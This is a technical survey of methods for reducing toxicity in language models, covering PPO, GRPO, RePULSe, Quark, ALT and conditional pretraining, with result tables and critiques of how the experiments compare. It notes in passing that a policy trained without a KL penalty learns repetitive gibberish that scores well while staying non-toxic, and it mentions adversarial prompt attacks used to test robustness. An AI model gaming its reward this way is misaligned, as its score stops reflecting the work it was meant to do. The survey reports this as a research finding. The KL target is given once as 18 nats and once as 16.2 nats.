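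| Non-toxicity scores | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.10 | +0.33, +0.27, +0.20, −0.80 | +0.72, +0.57, +0.43, −1.72 |
| 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 | +0.020, +0.007, −0.007, −0.020 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

All four texts in the second group are harmless. RLOO hardly distinguishes them, but GRPO pushes the last one down almost as hard as it pushes the toxic text in the first group. When most groups look like the second one, GRPO should therefore amplify the small score differences among harmless texts, and these differences draw a policy towards bland writing. *Text Detoxification* (2025) used GRPO with a non-toxicity classifier, but it trained a model to rewrite toxic sentences and also rewarded preserving their meaning, so it does not test this prediction.

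### Clipped updates

Generating text is slow, so PPO usually makes several updates from each batch. After the first update, the policy differs from π_old, the version that wrote the samples. PPO tracks the change with the ratio ρₜ = π(xₜ)/π_old(xₜ) and maximises

L = E[ min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ) ],

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. TRL's defaults are ε = 0.2 and four passes over each batch, while Faal and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and two passes.

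Suppose the policy gave "jerk" a probability of 0.10 when it wrote the batch, and the token has a negative advantage. At ε = 0.2, the token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability falls below 0.08. If its probability has instead risen, the gradient still pushes it down. Clipping therefore removes the incentive for large changes in the intended direction but still allows changes in the wrong direction to be corrected. It isn't a strict limit, because updates for other tokens can still change this token's probability.

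Clipping also doesn't limit the drift that accumulates across batches. A token that loses 20% of its probability in each of 20 batches ends with about 1% of its original probability. Only the KL penalty measures distance from the original model, so Hugging Face logs that distance separately from the change within each batch. If the program makes only one update per batch, ρₜ equals 1 and clipping has no effect.

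Another version of PPO, used in *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), replaces clipping with a KL term, subtracting a multiple of KL(π_old‖π). The term's weight is also called β, but the term measures how much the policy has changed since the latest batch, so it does not serve as a penalty against the reference model.

### What PPO did to GPT-2

Faal and colleagues applied the greedy-baseline method to the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The reward came from their own BERT classifier, trained on several related tasks. Their paper reports 200,000 training episodes (one sampled continuation each) in one place and 150,000 in another. They tested the model on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts held out from training. For each prompt, they sampled 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens and scored them with Perspective API.

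They compared it with PPLM, DAPT and DExperts. DAPT continues pretraining on non-toxic text. DExperts raises the probability of tokens that are likely under a model trained on non-toxic text and lowers the probability of tokens that are likely under a model trained on toxic text.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
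|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.642 | 0.700 | 0.357 | 0.234 |
| DAPT | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.287 | 0.139 |
| PPLM | 0.606 | 0.657 | 0.426 | 0.337 |
| DExperts | 0.684 | 0.668 | 0.343 | 0.216 |
| PPO | 0.174 | 0.040 | 0.118 | 0.005 |

Training reduced GPT-2's toxicity probability over 20 samples on toxic prompts from 0.70 to 0.04. If all continuations were independent and equally risky, this would mean that the share of individual continuations that were toxic fell from about 5.8% to about 0.2%. Perspective had no part in training, so the improvement was not confined to the classifier that supplied the reward. Given the prompt "I am 99 percent sure it was someone being", GPT-2 continued with an insult, while the trained model wrote "advisor, guiding the team". Without the KL penalty, training produced repetitive gibberish.

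The comparison with other methods is less reliable. On toxic prompts, DExperts had a higher expected maximum toxicity than untreated GPT-2. The gap of 0.042 is too large to be sampling noise, because with 2,000 prompts and a standard deviation of about 0.25, each average has a standard error below 0.006. Yet DExperts had a slightly lower toxicity probability than GPT-2, meaning that fewer prompts crossed the threshold. PPLM did worse than GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts by both measures.

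Other results for DExperts differ considerably. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists an expected maximum toxicity of 0.385 for the original GPT-2 Large, 0.314 for DExperts and 0.218 for PPO, with toxicity probabilities of 0.254, 0.128 and 0.044. The table probably mixes results from different versions of the scorer, since its figure for PPLM is 0.520, the same value that Lu and colleagues reported when the unmodified model scored 0.527. If the DExperts figure is equally old, its real improvement over GPT-2 was larger than the table suggests.

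PPO still beats DExperts there, but by about 0.10, compared with 0.23 on non-toxic prompts in the experiment by Faal and colleagues. The models differ in size, so this is only a rough check. Faal and colleagues most likely found a larger gap because they ran a weak version of DExperts. They list settings for training its two helper models but omit the weight that controls how strongly those models steer generation. Their results still show that PPO makes GPT-2 much less toxic, because both models went through the same test, but they are poor evidence of how far PPO surpasses a well-tuned alternative.

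They also tested the models on BOLD, a set of prompts about people and groups. For prompts about gender, race and religion, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity ranged from 0.46 to 0.53, and the trained model's from 0.21 to 0.24. Toxicity probability fell from at least 0.37 in every group to at most 0.034. Both models scored worse on BOLD than on non-toxic prompts in the main test. Faal and colleagues see this as bias in the language models, but Perspective tends to score harmless mentions of minorities as more toxic, which could produce the same pattern.

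Perplexity changed by less than 10% for most groups and fell for some. But for religion it rose by about a third, from 71.18 to 95.06, which suggests that the trained model's text on that subject had become unusual. The paper also reports a perplexity of 71.18 for GPT-2 on prompts about women, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

### The TRL runs on larger models

Hugging Face's detoxification tutorial extended PPO to models with up to 6 billion parameters. Its developers first had to deal with a shortage of toxic output. On a sample from RealToxicityPrompts, four small models produced text with average toxicity scores between 0.008 and 0.020, according to the classifier that would supply the reward. The developers chose GPT-Neo 125M, the most toxic of the four, for the smallest run. They also kept only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, so that the policy would produce more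 toxic continuations to learn from.

The other difficulty was memory, because PPO needs both the policy and the reference model, and a model with 6 billion parameters takes about 24 GB at 32-bit precision. Hugging Face halved this by using 16-bit numbers. It also had the two models share their first layers, which stayed frozen, so training changed only the remaining layers. The GPT-J model's name ends in "20shdl", which suggests that 20 of its 28 layers were shared.

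The developers found the larger models hard to train. The model collapsed if the learning rate was too high, and they had to choose a different rate for each size. Larger mini-batches made training smoother and improved the results. The developers used the classifier's raw output as the reward because it made training smoother than the alternatives they tried.

Hugging Face tested the models by prompting them with 400 toxic comments from another dataset, generating 30 tokens for each, and scoring the results with a separate classifier. The figures below are average toxicity scores, so they cannot be compared with expected maximum toxicity. The last column is a rough standard error for the reduction, calculated from the published standard deviations assuming the two samples were independent.

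| Model | Mean toxicity before | Mean toxicity after | Reduction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.019 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.019 | 0.021 |

Toxicity fell by half for GPT-Neo 2.7B, far more than chance would explain. For GPT-J, the reduction was smaller than its standard error, so the test does not show that training had any effect. These results do not establish that PPO works less well on large models, because the number of frozen layers and the learning rate also varied. Hugging Face proposed larger mini-batches and fewer shared layers for the largest model.

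### Why rare toxic outputs persist

Policy-gradient training becomes less effective as it succeeds. The slope of the average reward with respect to the logit of token x (the number that softmax turns into its probability) is

π(x) ( r(x) − r̄ ),

where r̄ is the average reward. When "jerk" has a probability of 0.1, the slope is 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.92), or −0.072. When its probability is 0.001, the slope is about −0.0008, which is 90 times weaker, although the insult is just as bad. In this two-token model without a KL penalty, plain gradient steps of a fixed size take nearly ten times as long to lower the probability from 1% to 0.1% as from 10% to 1%.

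That calculation uses the exact gradient, whereas real training depends on samples. In batches of 500 continuations, a text with a probability of one in 100,000 appears on average once every 200 batches. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that the text's probability can fall only indirectly in the other batches. It may fall because other texts gain probability or because the network has learned to avoid similar texts. These indirect effects can be strong, since the network uses the same weights for all texts, but they are not guaranteed to make every kind of insult less likely.

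A toxicity rate that looks small in a benchmark can still matter in use. Faal and colleagues' model had an estimated rate of 0.2% per continuation on toxic prompts. At that rate, a million continuations would include about 2,000 toxic ones. Selecting toxic prompts, as Hugging Face did, makes toxic outputs more frequent during training, but only until the policy learns to respond harmlessly to those prompts too.

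### RePULSe: sampling toxic text on purpose

The method that Zhao and colleagues propose, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find the texts that the policy should stop writing. This model, called the proposal, starts as a copy of the policy and learns to imitate the distribution

σ(y) ∝ π(y) e^(−κr(y)),

where κ sets the preference for low rewards. The factor π(y) keeps the search on texts that the policy might actually write. Suppose the policy writes a toxic text with a reward of 0.1 once in 1,000 times, and otherwise ordinary text with a reward of 0.9. At κ = 10, the toxic text makes up about 75% of σ.

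Each step has two parts. The policy generates a set of continuations and receives a normal RLOO update. The proposal generates another set, and the program weights each text y by σ(y)/π_q(y), where π_q(y) is the proposal's probability for y, to correct for the proposal's imperfect imitation of σ. The program then lowers the policy's log-probability of these texts, with a weight α relative to the normal update. The proposal is trained at the same time, and its target changes as the policy improves because σ depends on the current policy.

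Zhao and colleagues train the proposal with the forward KL divergence so that it covers many kinds of bad text instead of settling on one. They lower the probability of every text in the bad set because an ordinary policy gradient failed there. The policy gradient used the average reward of the bad texts as its baseline, so it raised the probability of those that were less bad than average.

A small experiment tested the idea with a toxicity classifier and DistilGPT2, a compressed GPT-2, as the policy. The policy continued the single prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could compute the total probability of 19 listed tokens, mostly swear words, without sampling. PPO and RLOO reduced this probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward. Without a KL penalty,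 the trained policy typically wrote "member member" or "contributor contributor", while the proposal distribution ended the same phrases with a vulgar word. With a strong KL penalty, the policy wrote more varied phrases such as "college professor", and RePULSe still gave a better trade-off than RLOO with an additional penalty for low rewards.

Two larger experiments used small chat models and reward models that judge general answer quality, so low-scoring outputs include nonsense and harmful advice as well as toxic text.

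| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL weight β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Reward that counts as bad | below −5 | below −7 |
| Test prompts and samples for each | 10,000 × 5 | 2,500 × 4 |
| Training runs averaged | 10 | 5 |

Zhao and colleagues trained both models on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. Because RePULSe needs samples from two models, they allowed it only half as many policy updates as the other methods. It still achieved a better trade-off between average reward (including the KL penalty) and the probability of bad outputs. For the smaller model, the improvement appeared where bad outputs were already rare, as expected from the argument about sampling. RePULSe also seemed to resist attacks that append an optimised string of tokens to the prompt, but that test used only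 10 prompts.

The advantage depends on training close to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, the policy still had much to learn, and standard methods with twice as many updates performed far better. Zhao and colleagues also expect the search to become harder when the original model is already well trained, because the proposal then produces few bad texts to learn from. The KL penalty also sets a limit, because once the policy maximises its penalised reward, any further reduction in bad outputs must lower that reward.

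### Runs from 2026

Recent papers have used the TRL toxicity task to test new training methods. Liu and colleagues used it to fine-tune GPT-Neo 2.7B with RINSE, a method for discarding samples that harm training. RINSE first runs PPO for several rounds. It then estimates how the resulting policy would have changed if each sample had been left out, removes the samples with the most harmful influence, and repeats those rounds without them.

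RINSE trains twice on each window, yet on average it reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard PPO. It was also more than twice as fast as an earlier filter that considered only a sample's effect within the current round. This suggests that many samples in a PPO batch hinder detoxification, as expected when advantage estimates are noisy. These results are about training speed and do not show that filtering would also remove the rarest toxic outputs.

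*Dr. Post-Training* (2026) keeps most of the TRL set-up, including its reward classifier, but tests the policy on 500 held-out prompts after every PPO step instead of only at the end. It plots the reward beside the score from an independent classifier to show whether both improve together.

GPT-Neo 2.7B, released in 2021, was not trained as a chat assistant, so it readily continues toxic prompts with toxic text. A current assistant that rarely does so would give PPO few toxic samples from the first batch.

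## Reward-conditioned training: Quark and its relatives

Unlike PPO, reward conditioning needs only the ordinary next-token prediction loss. Each training text has a label for its score, and during generation the model is always given the label for the best score.

### Control codes, target returns and toxicity tags

CTRL, a 2019 language model with 1.63 billion parameters, learned from documents that began with a control code naming their domain, such as Wikipedia. A user could then choose the style of the output by choosing the code. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to rewards. Its model reads a record of states, actions and returns (the sum of the rewards still to come) and learns to predict the actions. To get good behaviour, the user asks for a high return. In one demonstration, a model trained only on random walks through a graph produced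 shortest paths when asked for the highest return.

Gehman and colleagues tried the simplest form of reward conditioning for toxicity. They trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents, added a toxic or non-toxic tag to the start of each document in a random sample, and placed the non-toxic tag before each test prompt. Expected maximum toxicity fell only from 0.51 to 0.49 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.75 to 0.73 on toxic ones. DAPT, which uses no tags, reached 0.37 and 0.57. One likely reason for the weak effect is that each tag described a whole document, so it was a poor guide to the toxicity of any particular 20 tokens in it.

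### One round of Quark

In Quark, Lu and colleagues add K new tokens to the vocabulary, one for each band of reward, and repeat three steps:

1. The policy continues every training prompt with the best reward token placed in front. The scorer rates the results, and they join a pool that also keeps the samples from earlier rounds. (The first pool comes from the unmodified model, since the tokens mean nothing yet.)
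2. The program ranks the whole pool by score, cuts it into K groups of equal size, called quantiles, and gives each text the token of its group.
3. The policy trains on texts from all the quantiles, each with its own token in front.

The third step maximises

E[ ln π(y | k) − β Σ KL( π₀ ‖ π(· | k) ) ],

where y is a text from quantile k, the sum runs over the positions in y, and the average gives every quantile the same weight. The first term is the usual language-modelling objective. The second compares the policy, which sees the reward token, with the reference model, which sees the same text without it.

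Suppose K is 5 and the pool starts with five continuations of "You are such a". After one round of training, the policy writes five more with the best token in front of the prompt, which score 0.60, 0.90, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.98. The program then re-ranks all ten continuations, putting two in each quantile. The table tracks the original five, with token 5 as the best.

| Continuation | Non-toxicity score | Token in round 1 | Token in round 2 |
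|---|---|---|---|
| "jerk" | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| "pain to work with" | 0.62 | 2 | 2 |
| "hard worker" | 0.88 | 3 | 2 |
| "good listener" | 0.93 | 4 | 3 |
| "kind friend" | 0.97 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the reference model gives "jerk" a probability of 0.10. At β = 0.05, the formula for Quark's optimum changes that probability to 0.96 after token 1 and to the floor of 0.005 after token 5. These values are the limits for training to completion on five texts. In the toxicity experiment, Quark made 500 updates between rounds, spread over 85,000 prompts.

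The labels are relative, so "good listener" drops from token 4 to token 3 although its score has not changed. As the pool improves, each token represents a higher score. Lu and colleagues observed this, with toxicity falling over training for every token, including the worst, while the order from worst to best stayed the same.

Quark also ranks the continuations of all prompts together. A prompt that nearly always leads to insults may have no continuations in the top quantile at first, so the policy has to learn what the top-quantile token means from other prompts and apply it to this one. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* found that ranking all prompts together did not work for summarisation, where ranking the samples for each prompt separately was crucial.

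### Results on GPT-2 large

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 large with K = 5 and β = 0.05, using Perspective API as the scorer. They made 8,000 updates of 128 texts each, which took about 100 GPU-hours. They tested the model on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and on WritingPrompts, a collection of short-story prompts not used in training.

| Test and model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | dist-2 |
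|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts: GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| RealToxicityPrompts: PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| RealToxicityPrompts: Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 |
| WritingPrompts: GPT-2 | 0.572 | 0.610 | 12.99 | 0.82 |
| WritingPrompts: PPO | 0.234 | 0.048 | 15.49 | 0.81 |
| WritingPrompts: Quark | 0.193 | 0.018 | 14.49 | 0.82 |

PPO and Quark both removed most of the toxicity, and the effect carried over to story prompts. Quark did better than PPO on toxicity and perplexity in both tests. If the 25 continuations for each prompt were independent and equally likely to be toxic, the toxicity probabilities on RealToxicityPrompts would correspond to 2.9% toxic continuations for GPT-2, 0.18% for PPO and 0.14% for Quark. Quark would then produce about four fewer toxic continuations per 10,000 than PPO.

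Confirming a lead that small requires repeated training runs, but Lu and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to run enough random seeds for stable confidence intervals. They searched a grid of settings for Quark, with 2 to 10 quantiles, β from 0 to 0.3 and 1 to 16 rounds of sampling. They list neither a comparable search for PPO nor the settings they used for it, so some of Quark's lead may come from better tuning.

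The size of the drop from GPT-2 is also uncertain. Perspective API supplied both Quark's reward and the test scores, so a lower score could reflect less toxic text or text that exploits Perspective's errors. Lu and colleagues also took the GPT-2 figures from an earlier paper and scored their own models between January and May 2022, so any change to Perspective between the two papers would appear in the table as an effect of training. The comparison between PPO and Quark avoids this second problem because Lu and colleagues ran both themselves.

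### Which parts of Quark matter

Lu and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the method changed and measured the results on validation prompts. The first row below shows the results for standard Quark.

| Source of new samples | Quantiles used in training | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with the best token | All | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.83 |
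| Policy with a random token | All | 0.286 | 12.40 | 0.84 |
| Reference model | All | 0.291 | 12.53 | 0.80 |
| Policy with the best token | Best only | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.66 |
| Policy without tokens | Best only | 0.263 | 14.19 | 0.77 |

When Quark sampled only from the reference model, and so labeled only a fixed kind of text, expected maximum toxicity on the test prompts still fell to 0.291, from 0.527 for unmodified GPT-2. That is roughly 70% of the reduction that standard Quark achieved. The rest came from sampling with the highest-reward token. Samples drawn with random reward tokens were hardly more useful than the reference model's, presumably because few of them scored higher than the text already in the pool.

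Labels reduced toxicity far more in Quark than in the experiment by Gehman and colleagues. Quark labels short continuations instead of documents and uses five grades instead of two. It also started from a larger GPT-2, so we can't tell from these two experiments which difference mattered most.

Training on the best quantile alone gave the lowest toxicity of any variant, 0.115, but made the text less fluent and much less varied. Perplexity rose to 21.92, and dist-2, which measures the share of distinct word pairs, fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the policy overfitted to the few texts in the top quantile.

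Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison in simulated robot control, where they trained a model to copy only the best-scoring part of the data. Copying the top 10% scored 78.8 on a walking task, against 74.0 for conditioning on the return, and 65.9 on a hopping task, against 67.6. Copying the best examples therefore often earns as much reward as conditioning does. In Quark's case, the two methods differ in fluency and variety, which a robot benchmark does not measure.

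The last row of the table is hard to explain. If every training text has the same token, the token gives no information about the reward, so training on the best quantile should work much the same with the token as without it. The measured toxicities were 0.115 and 0.263. Some other difference between the two runs probably explains the gap, so these two rows are poor evidence that conditioning itself reduces toxicity.

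Using more quantiles lowered toxicity and raised perplexity slightly. Both effects are expected, because a larger number of quantiles, K, selects continuations more strictly and moves the policy further from the reference model. For a single prompt, a policy that exactly imitated the top 1/K of the reference model's continuations would have a KL(policy‖reference) of ln K, which is 0.7 nats for two quantiles, 1.6 for five and 2.3 for ten. Later rounds can increase this divergence, because their new samples come from a policy that has already moved.

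Sampling more often, with the number of updates held fixed, also lowered toxicity and made the text more varied. Perplexity first fell and then rose. Lu and colleagues suggest that a larger pool reduces overfitting at first, and that the policy then loses some fluency in exchange for a higher reward.

### Labels in ordinary words

Quark adds tokens to the vocabulary that initially have no meaning. ALT, the method in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, replaces them with phrases that already appear in GPT-2's pretraining data: "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". ALT still divides the samples into five equal groups by Perspective score, and its training loop is otherwise much like Quark's. It also adds an entropy bonus to the objective, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens.

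The phrases aren't literally true, because the groups are equal in size. A fifth of the pool is always labeled "very toxic", even after training has made toxic text rare and most of that fifth is harmless. The policy starts with the phrase's ordinary meaning and must learn the new one from the data.

On the RealToxicityPrompts test, ALT reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.082 and a toxicity probability of 0.004, with a perplexity of 12.31. The ALT paper describes this as 62% less toxic than PPO, but it compares ALT's scores from the late-2023 version of the Perspective API with a PPO score of 0.218 from 2022. The ALT paper also rescored Quark's published model with the newer version, which lowered the model's expected maximum toxicity from 0.196 to 0.148. If PPO's score had fallen by the same proportion, to about 0.165, ALT's advantage over it would be about 50%.

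The drop from Quark's 0.148 to ALT's 0.082 is a better comparison. The paper attributes it to the change of labels alone, but the entropy bonus and the scorer used in training also changed. ALT was trained on scores from roughly the version of Perspective later used to evaluate it, whereas Quark was trained on scores from the early 2022 version. A fair test would retrain Quark on the newer scores with the same entropy bonus as ALT. On WritingPrompts, the paper reports 0.113 for ALT and 0.193 for Quark, but the Quark figure is identical to the one from 2022, so it probably comes from the old scorer.

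ALT's experiment on summarising Reddit posts gives cleaner support for verbal labels, because a single fixed reward model scored both methods. Average reward was 3.58 for ALT, 3.52 for Quark and 3.38 for PPO. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Quark's summaries to PPO's 36% of the time and ALT's to PPO's 50% of the time. Training on richer feedback, GPT-3.5's free-form comments on each summary, brought no improvement, and GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same text.

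### Labels from the start of pretraining

Quark and ALT start from a model that has already learned to write toxic text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, instead added the labels during pretraining. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of web text and other documents. They scored every sentence with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it depending on whether its score passed a threshold. The models still learned from toxic sentences but associated them with the "bad" token. This method is offline, meaning the model never generates text during training.

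Korbak and colleagues sampled 4,096 unprompted texts from each model and averaged their toxicity scores. The average was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional pretraining. The conditionally trained model about matched the ordinary one on language-understanding benchmarks, though its text was slightly less varied. As with Quark, the same classifier produced both the labels and the test scores.

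They compared conditioning with four other ways of using the same scores. Of these, discarding the worst documents reduced toxicity the most. Reward-weighted regression weights each sentence by exp(r/β). Although the same factor appears in the formula for the ideal distribution π*, this method reduced toxicity only slightly, and the model lost much of its general ability.

Labelling individual sentences worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, which fits the explanation above for Gehman and colleagues' weak result. Korbak and colleagues also mention that Google got good toxicity results for its PaLM 2 model by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data.

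Models that switched to labelled sentences after ordinary pretraining on half or nine-tenths of the data ended up more toxic than the model that saw labels throughout, and the gap was wider when the labels came later. Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is better never to learn the behaviour than to learn and then unlearn it. Even their shorter labelled phase used about 300 million tokens, a far larger share of the training budget than fine-tuning normally receives.

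Conditional pretraining did not make the model safe against deliberate attack. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts designed to provoke offensive replies and refine them over ten rounds. The conditionally trained model stayed up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity kept rising without levelling off. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of each token in a toxic sentence, resisted these attacks best, but it lowered the model's accuracy on a reading test.

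More recent work applies labels during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning token at random positions in passages that a safety scorer has flagged, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text. The model learns to predict this token like any other. During generation, the program keeps several candidate continuations and drops those where the warning token is likely to come next. The model's prediction of the label thus serves as a built-in classifier, whereas Quark places a label before a text to request text of that kind. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same token and varies when in pretraining it and other safety measures begin. Both papers address harmful content in general, not only toxic language.

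### Conditioning or policy gradients?

Conditioning is simpler in practice than PPO. Quark needs no value model, advantage estimates or clipping, and Lu and colleagues report that it used fewer parameters and less training time than their PPO baseline. Quark can also learn from old samples, because a text scored in the first round remains a valid example of text with that score. PPO discards each batch after a few passes.

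Claims that these methods use samples efficiently need some care, however. If each of Quark's 16 rounds covered all 85,000 prompts, as the published algorithm specifies, the pool grew to at least 1.36 million texts, while training drew only 1.02 million samples from it. On average, each text would have been used about 0.75 times, compared with four times under TRL's PPO defaults, and texts from the last round would hardly ever have been used. The ALT paper reports matching PPO on summarisation with about 20% of the training samples, but that figure counts prompts, and ALT generated and scored 96 summaries for each prompt, or about 1.8 million in all.

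Ranking also discards the size of the differences between scores, which PPO keeps. In the second round of the example, "jerk" and "good listener" are two reward tokens apart, and so are "good listener" and "kind friend", but the first pair's scores differ by 0.73 and the second pair's by only 0.04. Quark treats these differences alike, although only the first concerns toxicity. In PPO the larger difference counts for more, so insults dominate the gradient as long as the policy still writes them. Quark's final model is also harder to predict because it depends on the number of quantiles and rounds and on the contents of the pool, whereas PPO's objective has a known optimum that does not depend on how training proceeds.

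A later paper with the same first author as Quark provides the most direct check on Quark's lead over PPO. In *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023) left GPT-2 large frozen and trained a second copy as an adapter. At each position, IPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for every token and rescales the results. The rows below differ only in the algorithm used to train the adapter.

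| Training algorithm | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quark | 0.138 | 0.031 | 11.94 |
| PPO | 0.125 | 0.029 | 12.47 |

This time PPO had lower toxicity, and Quark was better only on perplexity. The differences are small and the runs were again not repeated, so the results do not establish that PPO is better. But they suggest that Quark's earlier lead on toxicity depended on the set-up, perhaps on how well each method was tuned. In the original experiment, human raters saw no difference in toxicity between the two on RealToxicityPrompts.

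Quark has lower perplexity in all three comparisons, so this is its more credible advantage. Korbak and colleagues provide a little more evidence for conditioning. They tried reinforcement learning with KL penalties in their fine-tuning experiments but left it out because it was not competitive with supervised methods such as conditional training. They did not publish the settings or scores, so readers cannot tell whether the algorithm or its tuning caused the poor results.

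Unlike PPO, conditioning teaches the model what the worst label means, so the trained model can still write toxic text when given that label. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the tokens for the toxic quantiles before releasing a model. This cannot be done for ALT, whose labels are ordinary English words that anyone can type.

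## Experiments that change the strength of the KL penalty

A few papers removed the KL penalty or varied its weight β. Removing the penalty ruined a PPO run but hardly affected Quark.

### Training without the penalty

Faal and colleagues retrained the small GPT-2 without the KL term and published its continuations of five prompts. After "Two Asian girls are talking about", the model wrote "success, the government said today" and soon began repeating the fragment "cour". Three others ended in loops of "prec", "Recomm" and "the relationship with", and the fifth kept returning to "the situation". The model trained with the penalty continued the first prompt with a sentence about a film and its studio.

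None of the five broken texts is toxic, so the policy had learned to get good scores with broken text. Three of them attribute something to a government or a report, perhaps because official-sounding prose scores well. Faal and colleagues published only these samples from the run, with no toxicity, perplexity or diversity figures and no samples from earlier in training, so readers cannot tell how common the loops were or when they began.

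Lu and colleagues measured the effect of the KL penalty in Quark. They trained GPT-2 large to reduce toxicity with no KL term, with the exact KL at each token, and with a one-sample estimate that uses only the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. The table shows their results on validation prompts.

| KL term | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | dist-2 | dist-3 |
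|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.031 | 13.29 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| One-sample estimate | 0.194 | 0.038 | 13.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Exact | 0.194 | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Without the penalty, Quark's text remained varied and almost as fluent as before. The exact penalty lowered perplexity by 0.57, less than a third of the gap between the run without a penalty and unmodified GPT-2. Toxicity hardly changed. Lu and colleagues also varied β and found that, as expected, a higher β lowered perplexity but slightly raised toxicity.

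The one-sample estimate made perplexity worse than no penalty at all. Lu and colleagues suspect that the estimate was too noisy. Their formula suggests another explanation. If the program evaluates the log ratio on the training text, the objective becomes

ln π(y) − β ln( π₀(y)/π(y) ) = (1 + β) ln π(y) − β ln π₀(y).

The last term does not depend on the policy's weights, so this "penalty" only makes the ordinary training signal 5% stronger at β = 0.05. In that case, the first two rows of the table describe almost the same training method, and the 0.57 difference in perplexity between them is mostly chance. The exact penalty's benefit is also 0.57, and Lu and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so that benefit is uncertain too.

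### Why PPO may depend on the penalty more

The difference probably arises because Quark's training data already keep the model close to the original GPT-2, though no experiment has tested this directly. Without a penalty, PPO's objective is maximized by always producing the single highest-scoring continuation. Quark instead trains the model to imitate a pool of its own texts, beginning with samples from the unmodified GPT-2. At β = 0.05, the formula for Quark's optimum gives the pool about 95% of the weight and the reference model about 5%, so removing the penalty changes the target only slightly.

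Quark also trains one network on every quantile equally, so four-fifths of its training texts come from outside the best quantile. Training on the best quantile alone harmed fluency and variety far more than removing the KL term did, which supports the idea that varied samples help keep the model close to the original.

ALT complicates this explanation. It trains the same GPT-2 large as Quark with nearly the same loop, yet *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* reports that the KL penalty was important for keeping the policy from writing low-toxicity gibberish. ALT's entropy bonus may cause the gibberish, because it spreads probability over tokens that mostly make no sense in a given context. The bonus had a weight of 0.06, slightly larger than the KL penalty's 0.05, and without the penalty little except the sampled texts would counteract it.

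The same paper dropped the penalty for summarisation and dialogue without harming perplexity, which also removed the need to store the reference model. It suggests that the toxicity task was different because training started from a raw pretrained model, and the task was to continue a few words. The other tasks were more clearly defined, and training on them started from models already fine-tuned on good examples. Sampling may have mattered too. For summarisation, ALT's program drew tokens only from the most probable 90%, at a slightly lowered temperature, while for toxicity it drew training samples from the whole vocabulary, so improbable tokens could enter the toxicity pool more easily.

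Quark is hard to compare with Faal and colleagues' PPO because the experiments used different model sizes, scorers and amounts of training. A fair test would train the same starting model with each method against the same scorer, with and without the penalty, and measure the KL throughout.

### Letting the program choose β

In their main run, Faal and colleagues used the adaptive rule described earlier. It starts β at 0.1 and changes it by at most 1% per update to steer the measured KL towards 18 nats. The researcher thus chooses how far the policy may move, and the program adjusts β to keep it near that distance.

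At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the KL is zero. The rule then lowers β by 1% per update until the KL reaches the target of 16.2 nats. After 100 updates β is 0.037, and after 230 it is 0.01. So besides stopping excessive drift, the controller keeps weakening the penalty for as long as the policy stays close to the reference model, even if toxicity is already low.

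A KL target of 18 nats is large, allowing about 0.9 nats per token over 20 tokens. On toxic prompts, roughly 5.8% of GPT-2's continuations were toxic. Removing exactly those, while keeping the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, would produce a KL divergence of only about 0.06 nats. No network can make so precise a change, but a target 300 times as large leaves ample room for changes unrelated to toxicity.

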